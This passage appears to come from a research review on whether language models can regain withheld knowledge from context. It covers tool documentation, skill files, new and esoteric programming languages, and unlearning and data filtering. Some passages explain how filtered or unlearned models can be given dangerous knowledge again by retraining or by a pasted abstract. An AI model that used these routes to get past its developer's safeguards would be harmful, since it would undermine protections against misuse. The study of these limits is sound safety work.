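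An agent that can experiment produces some of the relevant material itself, which makes it easier to satisfy the argument's second premise, that such material is within reach. The benefit depends on how quick and informative the experiments are. A faulty program usually fails within seconds, often with a message explaining why, while a cell culture may take three weeks to fail without any sign of the cause.

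### Manuals and demonstrations

In 2023, developers mostly taught models to use tools through demonstrations, each pairing a request with the tool calls that fulfil it. *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models* (Hsieh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether documentation could replace demonstrations. The model, usually GPT-3.5, read descriptions of the available tools and wrote a plan, which a program then carried out. The model could not correct the plan afterwards, so these experiments measured what it could do from reading alone.

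They used six tasks. On three existing benchmarks, the scores without any demonstrations were:

| Task | Tools | No documentation | With documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, some with pictures (ScienceQA) | 7 | 78.3 | 79.9 |
| Arithmetic questions about tables (TabMWP) | 9 | 84.1 | 92.7 |
| Checking a statement against two pictures (NLVRv2) | 20 | 0.0 | 63.4 |

The zero is less striking than it looks, because the plan had to call image-processing modules by name and the model could hardly have guessed the names.

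Once the model had the documentation, demonstrations added little. Documentation alone worked about as well as 16 demonstrations on the table questions and 12 on the pictures. On the science questions, adding ten demonstrations to the documentation made the results slightly worse. Without documentation, the scores depended heavily on how many demonstrations the model saw and which ones.

The fourth task required tools that the model couldn't have seen before. Hsieh and colleagues took 200 commands for Google's cloud services and renamed them, so that "gcloud compute create" became "llmvm compute make". They then wrote 50 requests that each needed at least two commands. The documentation for all 200 didn't fit in the prompt, so a simple keyword search picked out the most relevant entries. The model did clearly better with documentation alone than with demonstrations alone, because a few demonstrations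 can't cover 200 commands. In one case the demonstrations showed how to copy data but not how to set the port, and the model guessed the option -P, which a familiar Linux command uses. The documentation gave the correct option, --port.

For Kalamang, Aycock and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with most of the benefit coming from examples and very little from explanations. The kind of text probably accounts for much of the difference. An entry in tool documentation resembles one in a word list, because it gives a name, what the name does and what must follow it. A model can use such an entry almost as written, but it has to interpret a grammar chapter on verb endings before applying it. The renamed commands are also an easy case, because a model that already understands virtual machines needs to learn only the new command for creating one.

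The last two tasks, editing pictures and tracking objects in videos, involved tools released after the model's training. Among them were Segment Anything, which outlines the objects in a picture, and Grounding DINO, which locates an object from a description. From the documentation, the model worked out how to combine such tools to do the same things as two even newer systems, Grounded-SAM and Track Anything. Hsieh and colleagues judged these results by inspection and gave no scores. The model learned when to call a program that outlines objects, not how to outline them itself. That may be enough to get around a capability limit, because a model given a tool and a page of instructions can do what its developer kept it from learning to do.

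### Trying out a poorly documented tool

Real documentation is often incomplete. In *PLAY2PROMPT*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a system for tools that have poor descriptions and no examples of use. To create examples, a language model first calls the tool with various inputs, reading the results and errors, until some calls work. For each working call, it then writes a question that the call would answer. With the greenhouse tool, it might discover that an opening of 0.5 works and then write a request for half-open vents.

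The system gives each example a score,

R = R_q + λR_e.

R_q is a rating from 1 to 3 for how clear the example is and how well the question fits the call. R_e is the negative of the score that the model that will use the tool gets on the question when given only the original documentation. λ sets the balance between R_q and R_e. The minus sign favours questions this model gets wrong, since those are the ones it can learn from.

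Next, the system rewrites the documentation. It examines the model's errors on the invented examples, drafts several new descriptions and keeps those that give the model the highest score. After a few rounds, the model receives the best description and some of the examples.

Fang and colleagues tried this on 310 requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, in which a program actually carries out the calls. They then repeated the test after randomly deleting about half the descriptions of the tools' inputs. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

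| Model | Original documentation | Original, after trying the tools | Half deleted | Half deleted, after trying the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 8B | 85.9 | 92.9 | 80.8 | 86.4 |
| LLaMA 70B | 90.8 | 94.5 | 86.1 | 89.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.0 | 92.5 | 77.8 | 87.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.4 | 94.9 | 88.7 | 91.6 |

The deletions lowered the models' scores by 3.7 to 9.2 points. After trying out the tools, every model scored within 1.5 points of its result with the original documentation, and two scored slightly above it. However, the function names and remaining descriptions still provided hints, and most of the functions were easy to use anyway. On a harder benchmark with 2,479 real-world interfaces, the method raised scores by 2.1 to 6.4 points.

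The invented examples usually helped more than the rewritten descriptions, and using both worked best. Withholding the manual for a piece of software may therefore do little to keep a system from operating it if the system can still call the software and see what happens.

### Skill files

Since late 2025, developers have also written instructions that agents can load by themselves. Anthropic introduced the Agent Skill, a folder that contains a text file of instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or reference material. The agent can look through the available skills and open one when a task seems to need it.

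In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million skills in spring 2026, including some duplicates, compared with 37,000 in a January count. The typical instruction file is about 1,200 tokens long, or three pages. To measure how much these files help, they collected 87 tasks from eight fields. Most of the tasks would take a specialist more than an hour. Each agent attempted every task three times without skills and three times with files containing expertise on that type of problem. A program checked the results, and the rules barred contributors from putting a task's answer in a file.

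Across 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. Li and colleagues also calculate how much of the possible improvement each one achieved:

g = (success with skills − success without) / (100 − success without).

GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, for example, went from 46.8% to 66.5%, so g = 19.7 / 53.2, or 37%. The average was 25.5%.

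The gains were largest in natural science, where success rose from 42.0% to 70.8%. It rose from 29.5% to 48.4% in cybersecurity, from 37.6% to 49.2% in software engineering, and from 45.7% to 55.4% in mathematics. On one task, detecting intrusions in a computer network, the files raised the agents' success rate from 0% to 81.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most with specialised procedures that training data covers poorly. If so, they should also help with a subject that a developer has filtered out of the training data, provided the model has enough background to follow them. Each field had only 5 to 16 tasks, so the pattern across fields is suggestive at best.

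Some of this improvement comes from ready-made scripts rather than learning, since many of the files behind the largest gains included scripts that an agent could run. Li and colleagues also didn't compare the skills with irrelevant text of the same length.

On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with the files, typically because a file prescribed an unnecessarily elaborate procedure or led the agent away from a simpler method that would have worked. The largest drop was 7.4 points, a net loss of four successes in 54 attempts (18 combinations with three attempts each), so some of these drops may be due to chance.

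Tasks with compact or standard-length skill files gained about 20 points, while those with comprehensive documentation gained only 0.7. Length may not be the whole reason, since different tasks came with different files, but Gemini's poor use of a 500-page grammar also suggests that length matters.

Li and colleagues also had agents write skill files for themselves before attempting a task. With these files, three leading models scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Sometimes the agent never opened the file it had written, and sometimes the file contained errors written as if they were certain. Writing it also used up effort that could have gone into the task. The system in *PLAY2PROMPT* did much better at writing its own instructions, but it could experiment with a tool and discard instructions that didn't work. Those experiments provided new information, which a model can't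 add by writing down only what it already believes.

The exact figures depend on the version of the benchmark. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that only 79 of the 87 current tasks were in an earlier set of 86, and that some of those 79 have changed. Most of the evidence also comes from agents that had a skill hand-picked for the task and no memory of earlier work, a limitation that *SkillBuffBench* (2026) aims to address. In ordinary use, an agent has to choose from whatever skills its owner has installed. The published gains are therefore a doubtful guide to what an agent will pick up by accident, but a better guide to deliberate misuse, since an attacker would also hand-pick the file.

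### A new programming language

Cangjie is a general-purpose programming language that Huawei released in June 2024, so there was little Cangjie code available for training. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, tested whether a model could learn the language while solving problems. They gave the model the official documentation and a working installation, but no collection of other people's code.

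Their agent could browse the table of contents, open a section, search the documentation by meaning, or look up a particular type of data. It could also run any piece of code, or submit a solution to a set of public tests. It had at most 15 turns, each with one such action, and its final program had to pass a separate set of private tests. On 155 short programming problems, the percentages solved were:

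| Model | No materials | One search | Up to five searches | Full agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.2 | 40.0 | 47.1 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.7 | 46.5 | 52.9 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2 | 59.4 | 65.8 | 81.9 |

DeepSeek and Qwen went from solving almost none of the problems to solving most of them within a few minutes of reading and testing. Claude's case is less clear because it solved 45% of the problems unaided. Shen and colleagues chose Cangjie because they expected current models to have had minimal exposure to it, but Claude had evidently encountered the language before.

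The agents did about as well at translating 165 programs from Java. Without materials, DeepSeek and Qwen both scored zero, while as full agents DeepSeek scored 64.2% and Qwen 72.1%. All three models correctly fixed more than half of 32 buggy programs even with no documentation. They could see what Cangjie looks like from the faulty program, which is in-context learning from a single example.

Shen and colleagues tested how much running code mattered by taking that ability away from Qwen, along with the public tests. Its score on the programming problems fell from 73.5% to 53.5%, about the same as with five searches. The score was also 53.5% when Qwen could run code but couldn't search by meaning, so the agent needed both abilities. It usually started by reading, then ran and revised its code, but with the faulty programs it often ran the code first to see the error.

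The full agents also beat two models specially trained on Cangjie, one of which scored 34.8% on writing programs and the other 61.2% on translating them. Those models were far smaller, with about 7 billion parameters each, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether training or reading works better in general. It does show that a strong model given a few files of documentation can outperform a weak model that has been through a costly training project.

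Cangjie was also a fairly easy language to learn from a manual, because a model that knows Java already knows most of its concepts. The problems were short, and Shen and colleagues leave open how well the method would work for a large project.

### Five esoteric languages

Less familiar languages should be a harder test. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, March 2026) tested models on five esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes or puzzles and seldom use for real work. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems, 20 at each of four difficulty levels, ranging from printing a greeting to classical algorithms. They used the same problems for every language.

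One of the languages, Brainfuck, has only eight commands. They move along a row of memory cells, raise or lower the current cell by one, read or print a character, and start and end loops. It has no variables and no command for adding two numbers. The code `[->+<]` adds the current cell to the next one by counting the first down and the second up. Even a program that adds 5 and 7 has to turn the typed characters into numbers and then work out the digits of the answer one by one.

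In Befunge-98, the program is a grid, and commands change the direction in which the computer reads it. Programs in the Shakespeare language look like plays. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Unlambda builds everything, including numbers, out of functions.

The models received full documentation of about 80 to 140 lines for each language and wrote programs without being able to run them. In some conditions they also saw three solved examples, or got the test results and could revise the program up to five times. A solution counted only if it passed all six tests. In Python, the best models solved all 80 problems. In the esoteric languages, the best result was nine problems (11.2%), which GPT-5.4 solved in Befunge-98 with feedback. No model solved a problem above the easiest level in any of the five languages, and none solved any in Whitespace.

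The worked examples added less than one point on average. This is surprising because Sharma and Chopra's list shows that the examples were solutions to three of the 80 test problems, so a model could have scored 3.8% by copying them.

These scores look like strong evidence that a manual isn't enough. Sharma and Chopra attribute them mainly to how rare the languages are. On the code-sharing site GitHub, they counted 684,596 projects labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare. They accept that the languages are hard by design, but argue that difficulty alone can't explain such low scores, since AI systems have solved olympiad problems and made mathematical discoveries.

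That argument isn't convincing. The solution to an olympiad problem is hard to find but easy to write down, while adding two numbers in Brainfuck is easy to work out but hard to write. Sharma and Chopra say that settling the matter would take an invented language that models had seen to varying degrees in training. They also report no human scores, and a good programmer with the same few attempts might do badly too. One author wrote solutions to most of the problems using only the documentation, but could run the code while doing so.

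The Whitespace language ignores all visible characters, but the benchmark's interpreter (the program that runs the code) rejected any program that contained one. Models kept adding visible text, such as formatting marks, even when told not to. The spaces and line breaks in that text would probably have broken many of the programs anyway, but the score of zero partly measures whether a model can output code without visible text.

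### The same problems with more freedom

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), a follow-up in June, shows how much the restrictions mattered. The researchers gave agents the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. The agents had a short reference card for the language and could edit files and run code without limit. They could submit three solutions to each problem, and after each one were told only how many hidden tests it had passed. Files they made for one problem stayed available for the next.

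Two of the models had also taken part in March, which allows a direct comparison. The March figures are each model's best under any of the conditions, in per cent:

| Language | GPT-5.4, March | GPT-5.4, June | Kimi K2.5, March | Kimi K2.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2 | 98.8 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2 | 100 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 100 | 0 | 31.3 |
| Shakespeare | 2.5 | 100 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

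The same model, GPT-5.4, went from almost complete failure to almost complete success. An evaluator who relied on the March test would have concluded that it couldn't program in these languages even with the manual. The March score was a true lower bound on B, but nearly useless.

An agent that can run code won't necessarily get this result. In March, the researchers had reported on the benchmark's website, EsoLang-Bench, that agents with interpreters did about twice as well as models without them, and that Codex scored 13.8% on Brainfuck. Codex can run different models, so it may not have used the same one in March as in June.

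The strongest agents got around the difficulty of Brainfuck by writing programs to generate most of it, which Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming. Nobody had suggested this to the agents. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. Its fourth, which had to add two whole numbers, was 1,884 characters long and failed. The agent then wrote a Python program that kept track of the memory cells by name and produced the Brainfuck code. The generated code was 24,500 characters long and passed every test. The agent reused and extended the same Python program for later problems.

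When the researchers did not let the agents use Python programs to produce the Brainfuck code, Opus fell from 64 problems solved out of 80 to 27, and GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 29. GPT-5.4 had solved only five in March, so the freedom to test and revise seems to have helped a good deal even without the Python programs. JavaScript and Rust worked nearly as well as Python for producing the code, so the agents needed an ordinary language they already knew, but not Python in particular.

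An agent may therefore be able to regain a programming language that its developer has removed if the developer leaves it others. If it can write a translator, it only has to understand the missing language's rules well enough to build one and to recognise when the output is wrong, without becoming fluent.

The June results are also evidence against rarity being the main reason for the low scores in March. Brainfuck is by far the most common of the four languages on GitHub, but it was the hardest or tied for hardest for five of the six agents. Whitespace, which has only 125 projects there, was the easiest for all six, though for GPT-5.4 it tied with two other languages. How awkward a language is to write by hand seems to matter more than how often it appears in a model's training data.

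### Differences between agents

Freedom to experiment helped some agents much more than others. The averages over the four languages, next to scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real Python projects, were:

| Agent | Esoteric languages | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.9 | 79.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.3 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32.5 | 73.0 |
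| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7 | 73.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.3 | 76.8 |

Kimi and GPT-5.4 are almost equally good at ordinary Python work but score nearly 90 points apart here, a clear example of two systems with similar competence and very different abilities to learn. The agents ran in different software, but when Sharma and colleagues moved the two strongest agents to the software that Kimi used, those agents solved only one or two fewer problems out of 80. A system's score on familiar work is therefore a poor guide to how long its limits will last.

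More attempts didn't close the gap. When the researchers varied the number of test runs allowed per problem from three to unlimited, Opus improved steadily but Haiku stayed near the bottom, probably because it couldn't work out from the error messages what to change.

Advice didn't help much either. Sharma and colleagues wrote a summary of Opus's strategy and gave it to the weaker agents. Sonnet still solved 12 Brainfuck problems, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8. They then added a small Python library, taken mostly from Opus's work, with general routines for building Brainfuck programs but no solutions to the problems. With the library, Sonnet solved 64, as many as Opus, and GPT-5.4 mini solved 53, but Haiku solved only 7.

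So the mid-level agents could use the code but couldn't write it themselves, even when given a description of it. This fits the finding that many of the most useful skill files contained working scripts. Developers also can't judge a weaker model only by what it discovers for itself, because a stronger model, possibly from another company, can write the code once, and anyone can then put it in the weaker model's context.

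Both studies used models from early 2026 or before, and much stronger ones have appeared since. GPT-5.4 scored 99.7% on the public problems, which leaves little room to measure differences among the strongest models. Sharma and Chopra planned to add at least 40 unpublished problems in November 2026, and possibly a new language.

It is less certain how much of the June result was learning. Brainfuck dates from 1993, and its documentation and many programs written in it are public. In March, the interpreter already accepted most of the Brainfuck programs that GPT-5.4 wrote, although they usually did the wrong thing. Sharma and colleagues can't inspect the training data of commercial models, and don't claim that the languages were new to the models. There is no such doubt that Python was new to talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931.

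## Supplying knowledge that a model was denied in training

Talkie doesn't know Python because its training text predates the language. A developer who filters virology out of a training set wants the same kind of ignorance in a model that is otherwise up to date. How long that ignorance lasts once someone pastes in a virology paper depends a good deal on what else the model knows.

### Tigers and zebras

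Shumailov and colleagues, who gave ununlearning its name, divide knowledge into axioms, which are basic facts and features, and theorems, which follow from them. Their illustration has six axioms (ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops) and three animals:

- a cat has ears, eyes and a tail;
- a tiger is a cat that is big and striped;
- a zebra is big and striped, and gallops.

Suppose a developer wants a model that can't reason about tigers, and removes the concept completely. The model still knows about cats, and it still knows what "big" and "striped" mean because it needs both for zebras. A user only has to write that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. The developer could remove "striped" as well, but then the model would get zebras wrong.

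In the paper's notation, X̂ is the knowledge to remove, M is the original model and M̂ is the model after unlearning. The claim is that for some prompt

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂).

In other words, when someone asks about the removed material, the altered model with the prompt answers much as the original did without it.

Even perfect removal doesn't stop a model from relearning what a tiger is from a one-line definition. A model that never read about tigers would still know about cats, size and stripes, so it could understand the definition. An exactly unlearned model is, by definition, indistinguishable from that model, so it would understand the one-line definition equally well.

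The paper is conceptual and has no experiments, so it doesn't show how close the two sides of the formula come for a real model and a real subject. The tiger is also a convenient example, because in this tiny world its definition contains everything there is to know about it. Real tigers carry their young for about three and a half months, which nobody could work out from the idea of a big striped cat, so the prompt would have to include that number. The more of the removed knowledge follows from what is left, the shorter the prompt can be. Developers may find it hard to judge in advance how much will follow because, as Shumailov and colleagues point out, it isn't always obvious what a model can infer from a set of harmless facts.

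### Filtered models with an open book

O'Brien and colleagues ran the most direct experimental test. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, one on unfiltered data and the others on data filtered with their blocklist and classifier. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pre-training documents and 9% of those in a shorter final stage.

To measure what the filtered models had lost, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that uses harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous biology. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, when chance is 25%, so the researchers dropped every question that three other models could guess from the answers alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version.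 Their general abilities hardly changed.

The filtered models remained resistant to relearning the removed subject through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about it, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. Training on harmless Wikipedia text did not change their scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics.

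O'Brien and colleagues don't consider the 10,000 steps much of an obstacle, since they took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They think an attacker would have more trouble collecting good training text, because the datasets and tests used in their own study had cost over $200,000 to make.

In one test, the researchers put 16 solved questions about other facts in the prompt. This helped the filtered models little, at least when the models rated each answer separately. In another test, the researchers supplied the missing information itself. A language model wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Given the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well.

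This supports the ununlearning argument, but the test is fairly easy. If a layperson can find the answer in the abstract, so can a model that reads well and knows little biology. The result shows that filtering doesn't stop a model from using a fact it is given. It is much harder to determine whether the same model could study a textbook and then solve a problem that the textbook doesn't answer, and that question matters more for misuse. O'Brien and colleagues argue that when a model could look up information with a search tool, a person usually could too, so the model may add little. That is less reassuring when the source is a technical paper that the model can follow but the person can't.

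The researchers also had a language model rewrite the removed documents with wrong information and mixed the results into the training data, hoping that a model with false beliefs would be harder to correct than one with none. The models' scores often went up instead. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the field to exploit hints in the questions, and that documents written one at a time don't give a model a coherent false belief.

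### When suppression works better than absence

Shumailov and colleagues assumed that if perfectly unlearned models are vulnerable to ununlearning, imperfectly unlearned ones can only be more so. Models with circuit breaking were a counterexample in the open-book test. They often failed the questions even when the prompt contained the answer, although, unlike the filtered models, they had been trained on the dangerous material.

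This makes sense because a filtered model reads a virology abstract as well as it can, like any other unfamiliar text, while circuit breaking interferes with the reading itself. By the strict definition of unlearning, that interference is a fault, because a model that had never seen the data could still read about the subject. So a method can resist information in the context only by departing from the ideal of a model that never learned the subject.

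*Forget to Know, Remember to Use (2025)* treats the same behaviour as a defect. After ordinary unlearning, models failed to use a correct fact stated in the prompt. The paper adds a term to the training objective that keeps the unlearned model's answers close to the original model's whenever the relevant text is in the context. With this term added to three unlearning methods, the models could use the supplied fact again and forgot no less. This is probably what a developer wants for private or outdated information, because a user who supplies her own address expects the model to read it. For a dangerous subject, it removes the one advantage that suppressing knowledge had over leaving it out of training, which was that the model failed to use the knowledge even when a prompt supplied it.

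O'Brien and colleagues found that combining filtering with circuit breaking gave better protection overall than either alone. But none of their models withstood an attacker who could both retrain the model and supply the missing text. If a model's weights are open, anyone with some skill and a modest budget can do both.

### Filtering a whole field

Rathi and Radford removed a much larger subject, medicine, from the training data as a harmless stand-in for something dangerous. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they filtered out individual tokens, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they filtered out whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one wrongly stated that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

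The effect grew with model size. This is encouraging for developers, because most safeguards get worse as models improve. Rathi and Radford doubt that the trend will continue indefinitely. They suggest that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples that get past the filter, or from a few examples that a search tool puts in its context. As a precedent for the first, they cite GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model trained on English documents with an occasional French phrase. Researchers could still get some basic French out of it.

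Even then, they argue, filtering would be useful. A model that lacks knowledge of a subject has to reason about it at length before it can help, and that written reasoning gives a monitor much more to inspect than a quick answer from memory.

### Knowledge in a removable part of the network

Filters make mistakes, and a few researchers have tried to limit the damage by controlling where in the network the knowledge goes. In selective gradient masking, a method from Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, the model does read the unwanted text, but only a small reserved part of its weights can learn from it. Call these weights θ_forget and the rest θ_retain. Training then goes as follows:

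1. On text that a classifier has flagged, the algorithm works out how each weight should change and then sets the changes to θ_retain to zero.
2. On text that is clearly harmless, it switches θ_forget off, so that the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
3. On text of uncertain status, all the weights learn as usual.
4. After training, the developer sets θ_forget to zero, which deletes whatever it has learned.

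The advantage comes from the third step, because once the reserved weights specialise in a subject, unflagged text on that subject mostly changes them too. One small model was trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. The network outside the reserved weights learned about as much from 144 million unflagged Spanish tokens as it would have from 965,000 in ordinary training, which is less than 1% as many.

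In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a model with one removable module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The developer can keep a module in for approved users and remove it for everyone else. Since each of the four modules can be kept or removed, a single training run yields 16 combinations. With a module removed, the model did about as badly on that subject as a model trained on data filtered to exclude it, and was about as resistant to relearning it from a small amount of retraining.

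They tested models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and also found that removal became more effective with scale, compared with an unfiltered model of the same size. Roland and colleagues note in their summary of the work that the larger filtered models were still better at the removed subject in absolute terms than the smaller ones. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models can therefore widen even as each new filtered model performs better on the subject than the last.

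A method that imitates filtering this closely should also share its weakness to information in the context, as Shilov and colleagues expect, though they didn't test it. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of Roland and colleagues' announcement asked whether such methods would still be useful once models could learn or derive what was missing. The reply was that they would, because an attacker would have to supply a great deal of virology, perhaps millions of tokens, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers could notice this and step in. The argument, as in Rathi and Radford's answer, is that the limit may be temporary but lifting it would be slow and conspicuous. That is a respectable defence when a lot is missing, but it is weaker when one abstract is enough, because the developer has little to notice.

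### Recovering knowledge and learning it

When a model regains a subject after unlearning, it may have learned something new or only recovered knowledge it still had. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows recovery in a model that was trained on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors and then made to unlearn ten of those authors. The paper tested whether the model could still give an author's full name from a birthplace and date of birth, and after enough unlearning it never could.

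They then retrained it on one of two harmless sets of questions. The first set included the forgotten authors' names in the questions but never as the answers. One question might be where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The second set had full names as the answers, in exactly the form of the test, but only for other authors.

The second set, the similarly worded questions, restored more than the first with all three unlearning methods tested, though one might expect the first to help more. With one method, the second set brought back forgotten names after only a few steps, while the first restored nothing even after many.

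The name Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti doesn't appear in the second set, and no one could guess it from other people's names, so it must still have been in the weights after unlearning. Apparently the unlearning had mostly taught the model not to complete a certain kind of sentence, and training on other names undid that. When the researchers paraphrased the forget set into many forms before unlearning, the model recovered the names much less readily.

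The study's standard of comparison is a model retrained without the forgotten data, which shouldn't be able to produce the names after such practice because it never had them. This follows from the definition of retraining, so it doesn't need to be measured. The same reasoning gives a test for information supplied in the context, although the study changed weights. If a model produces a fact that its context neither contains nor implies, the fact was in its weights. But a model that gives the right answer only after reading it may still have had it in its weights.

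*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms (2026)* describes trials that could show whether text in a prompt supplies the forgotten knowledge or helps the model recall knowledge it still has. The trials vary the amount of text and take it from the forgotten material, material the model was meant to keep, or general Wikipedia articles. If an unrelated article restored as much knowledge as the forgotten text did, the article could hardly have supplied that knowledge.

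By this standard, O'Brien's filtered models did learn from the abstracts. Without the abstracts, the models scored near chance on the harder version of the biology test, and neither 16 other questions nor harmless retraining raised their scores much.

The amount of retraining that a model needs is another clue. Shilov and colleagues removed biology in several ways from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They then measured how much biology text it took to bring each version back to the level of an unfiltered model:

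| Method of removal | Tokens needed, in millions |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method applied after training | 13 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 |

RMU disrupts a model's internal representation of the unwanted text. Restoring the knowledge it suppressed took about a seventh of the text that the other models needed to learn the subject.

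### What talkie learned about Python

Talkie is a much clearer example of missing knowledge than any unlearned model. Levine and colleagues tested it on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, with a few randomly chosen Python functions in the context as examples. The model had 100 attempts at each problem and passed if at least one program was correct.

This rule is lenient, because a model that gets a problem right with probability p at each independent attempt passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^100, which is 63% when p is one in a hundred and almost 10% when p is one in a thousand. Even so, talkie solved only problems that needed either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to one of the examples. It did far worse than its "modern twin", a model with the same architecture trained on web text. Results for models trained on old text improved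 with scale, but slowly.

The best of its solutions concerns a cipher. The problem supplied a function that encodes a word by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and asked for the function that decodes it. If a is 0 and z is 25, encoding turns the letter x into

(x + 5) mod 26,

where "mod 26" means the remainder after division by 26. The letter v is number 21, so it becomes 26 mod 26 = 0, which is a. Talkie copied the function and changed one character, the plus sign before the 5, to get

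(x − 5) mod 26.

Applied to a, this gives −5 mod 26. In Python the answer is 21, which is v again.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, and it may. People in 1930 knew about ciphers, and the problem included the words "encode" and "decode". But a model that mostly copies its examples and sometimes gets a sign wrong could also produce this program once in 100 attempts. It would help to know how many attempts were correct. The result also involved some luck, because Talkie had no information about how Python computes the remainder of a negative number. In several other programming languages, −5 mod 26 is −5, and the same edit would fail for the first five letters of the alphabet.

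In *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, the novelist and programmer Sloan (2026) is sure that an intelligent person from the 1930s could learn Python without any problem. He concludes that talkie can't really do it, though he adds that the tests so far are only preliminary. The comparison is a little unfair because the person would presumably get a textbook, a computer and several months, while talkie got a handful of functions and no way to run its programs.

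Sloan also asked Talkie whether electric circuits might correspond in some way to George Boole's logic, a connection that Claude Shannon made in the late 1930s and that digital computers are based on. Its answer was no, but Sloan doesn't consider this a fair test either, because nobody had trained the model to reason at length.

The gap between talkie and its twin is also hard to interpret. The twin had already learned some Python from computer code in its training text, so its lead partly reflects that knowledge rather than better learning. Badly scanned training text may account for some of the rest. In controlled experiments using the same amount of computation, training on conventional machine transcriptions of old texts gave 30% of the performance that human transcriptions gave, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Talkie came close to its twin in basic language understanding and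 arithmetic, so it was not weak at everything.

Some later text did leak into the training data. An earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion parameters, had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the laws of the New Deal. Leaks could only have helped talkie with Python, so they can't explain its failures there. But they are a bad sign for filtering, because the filter let later text through even though it is far easier to tell whether a document dates from before 1931 than whether it would help someone make a weapon.

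In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training a larger successor at about the level of GPT-3, which they hoped to release that summer. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model comparable to the original ChatGPT. Both models would be more informative test subjects, because Pan and colleagues found that larger models learn better from examples.

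### Narrow gaps and wide ones

O'Brien's filtered models lacked knowledge of one area of biology but handled an abstract from it well. Talkie lacked knowledge of Python, as well as software, keyboards, files and the concept of a digital computer, and it learned very little. These results might suggest that a gap in a model's knowledge lasts if it is wide but not if it is narrow. In terms of the tiger example, the filtered models still had most of their axioms, while talkie was missing many of its own.

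But the tests differed in the task as well as the size of the gap. O'Brien's models had to find an answer in a paragraph, while Talkie had to write a working program. Talkie might have done quite well on multiple-choice questions about a paragraph on Python, and O'Brien's models might have done badly if asked to design an experiment.

Other results bear more directly on width, but they don't all agree. Roland and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories after filtering out three of the 48 topics, including deadlines. It predicted stories about deadlines as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 65% of its training. The filter left little gap, presumably because stories about deadlines share most of their content with other stories. Rathi and Radford's filter, which removed all of medicine, set their largest model back by a factor of thousands. The contrast is very large,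 though the measurements come from different models and kinds of text.

Shilov's table suggests that filtering out more subjects does little to slow relearning. The broader filter removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science along with biology, yet the model needed only 8% more text to catch up than it did after the narrower filter. Perhaps 85 million tokens of biology already contain most of the chemistry needed to understand it. A few hundred pages supplied through the context may not, so background knowledge may matter more there than in retraining.

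A result from Rathi and Radford hints at this. Their filtered models could tell medical text from other text nearly as well as unfiltered ones, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Given a medical textbook, such a model would recognize roughly what kind of book it was but would lack the distinctions needed to follow the later chapters.

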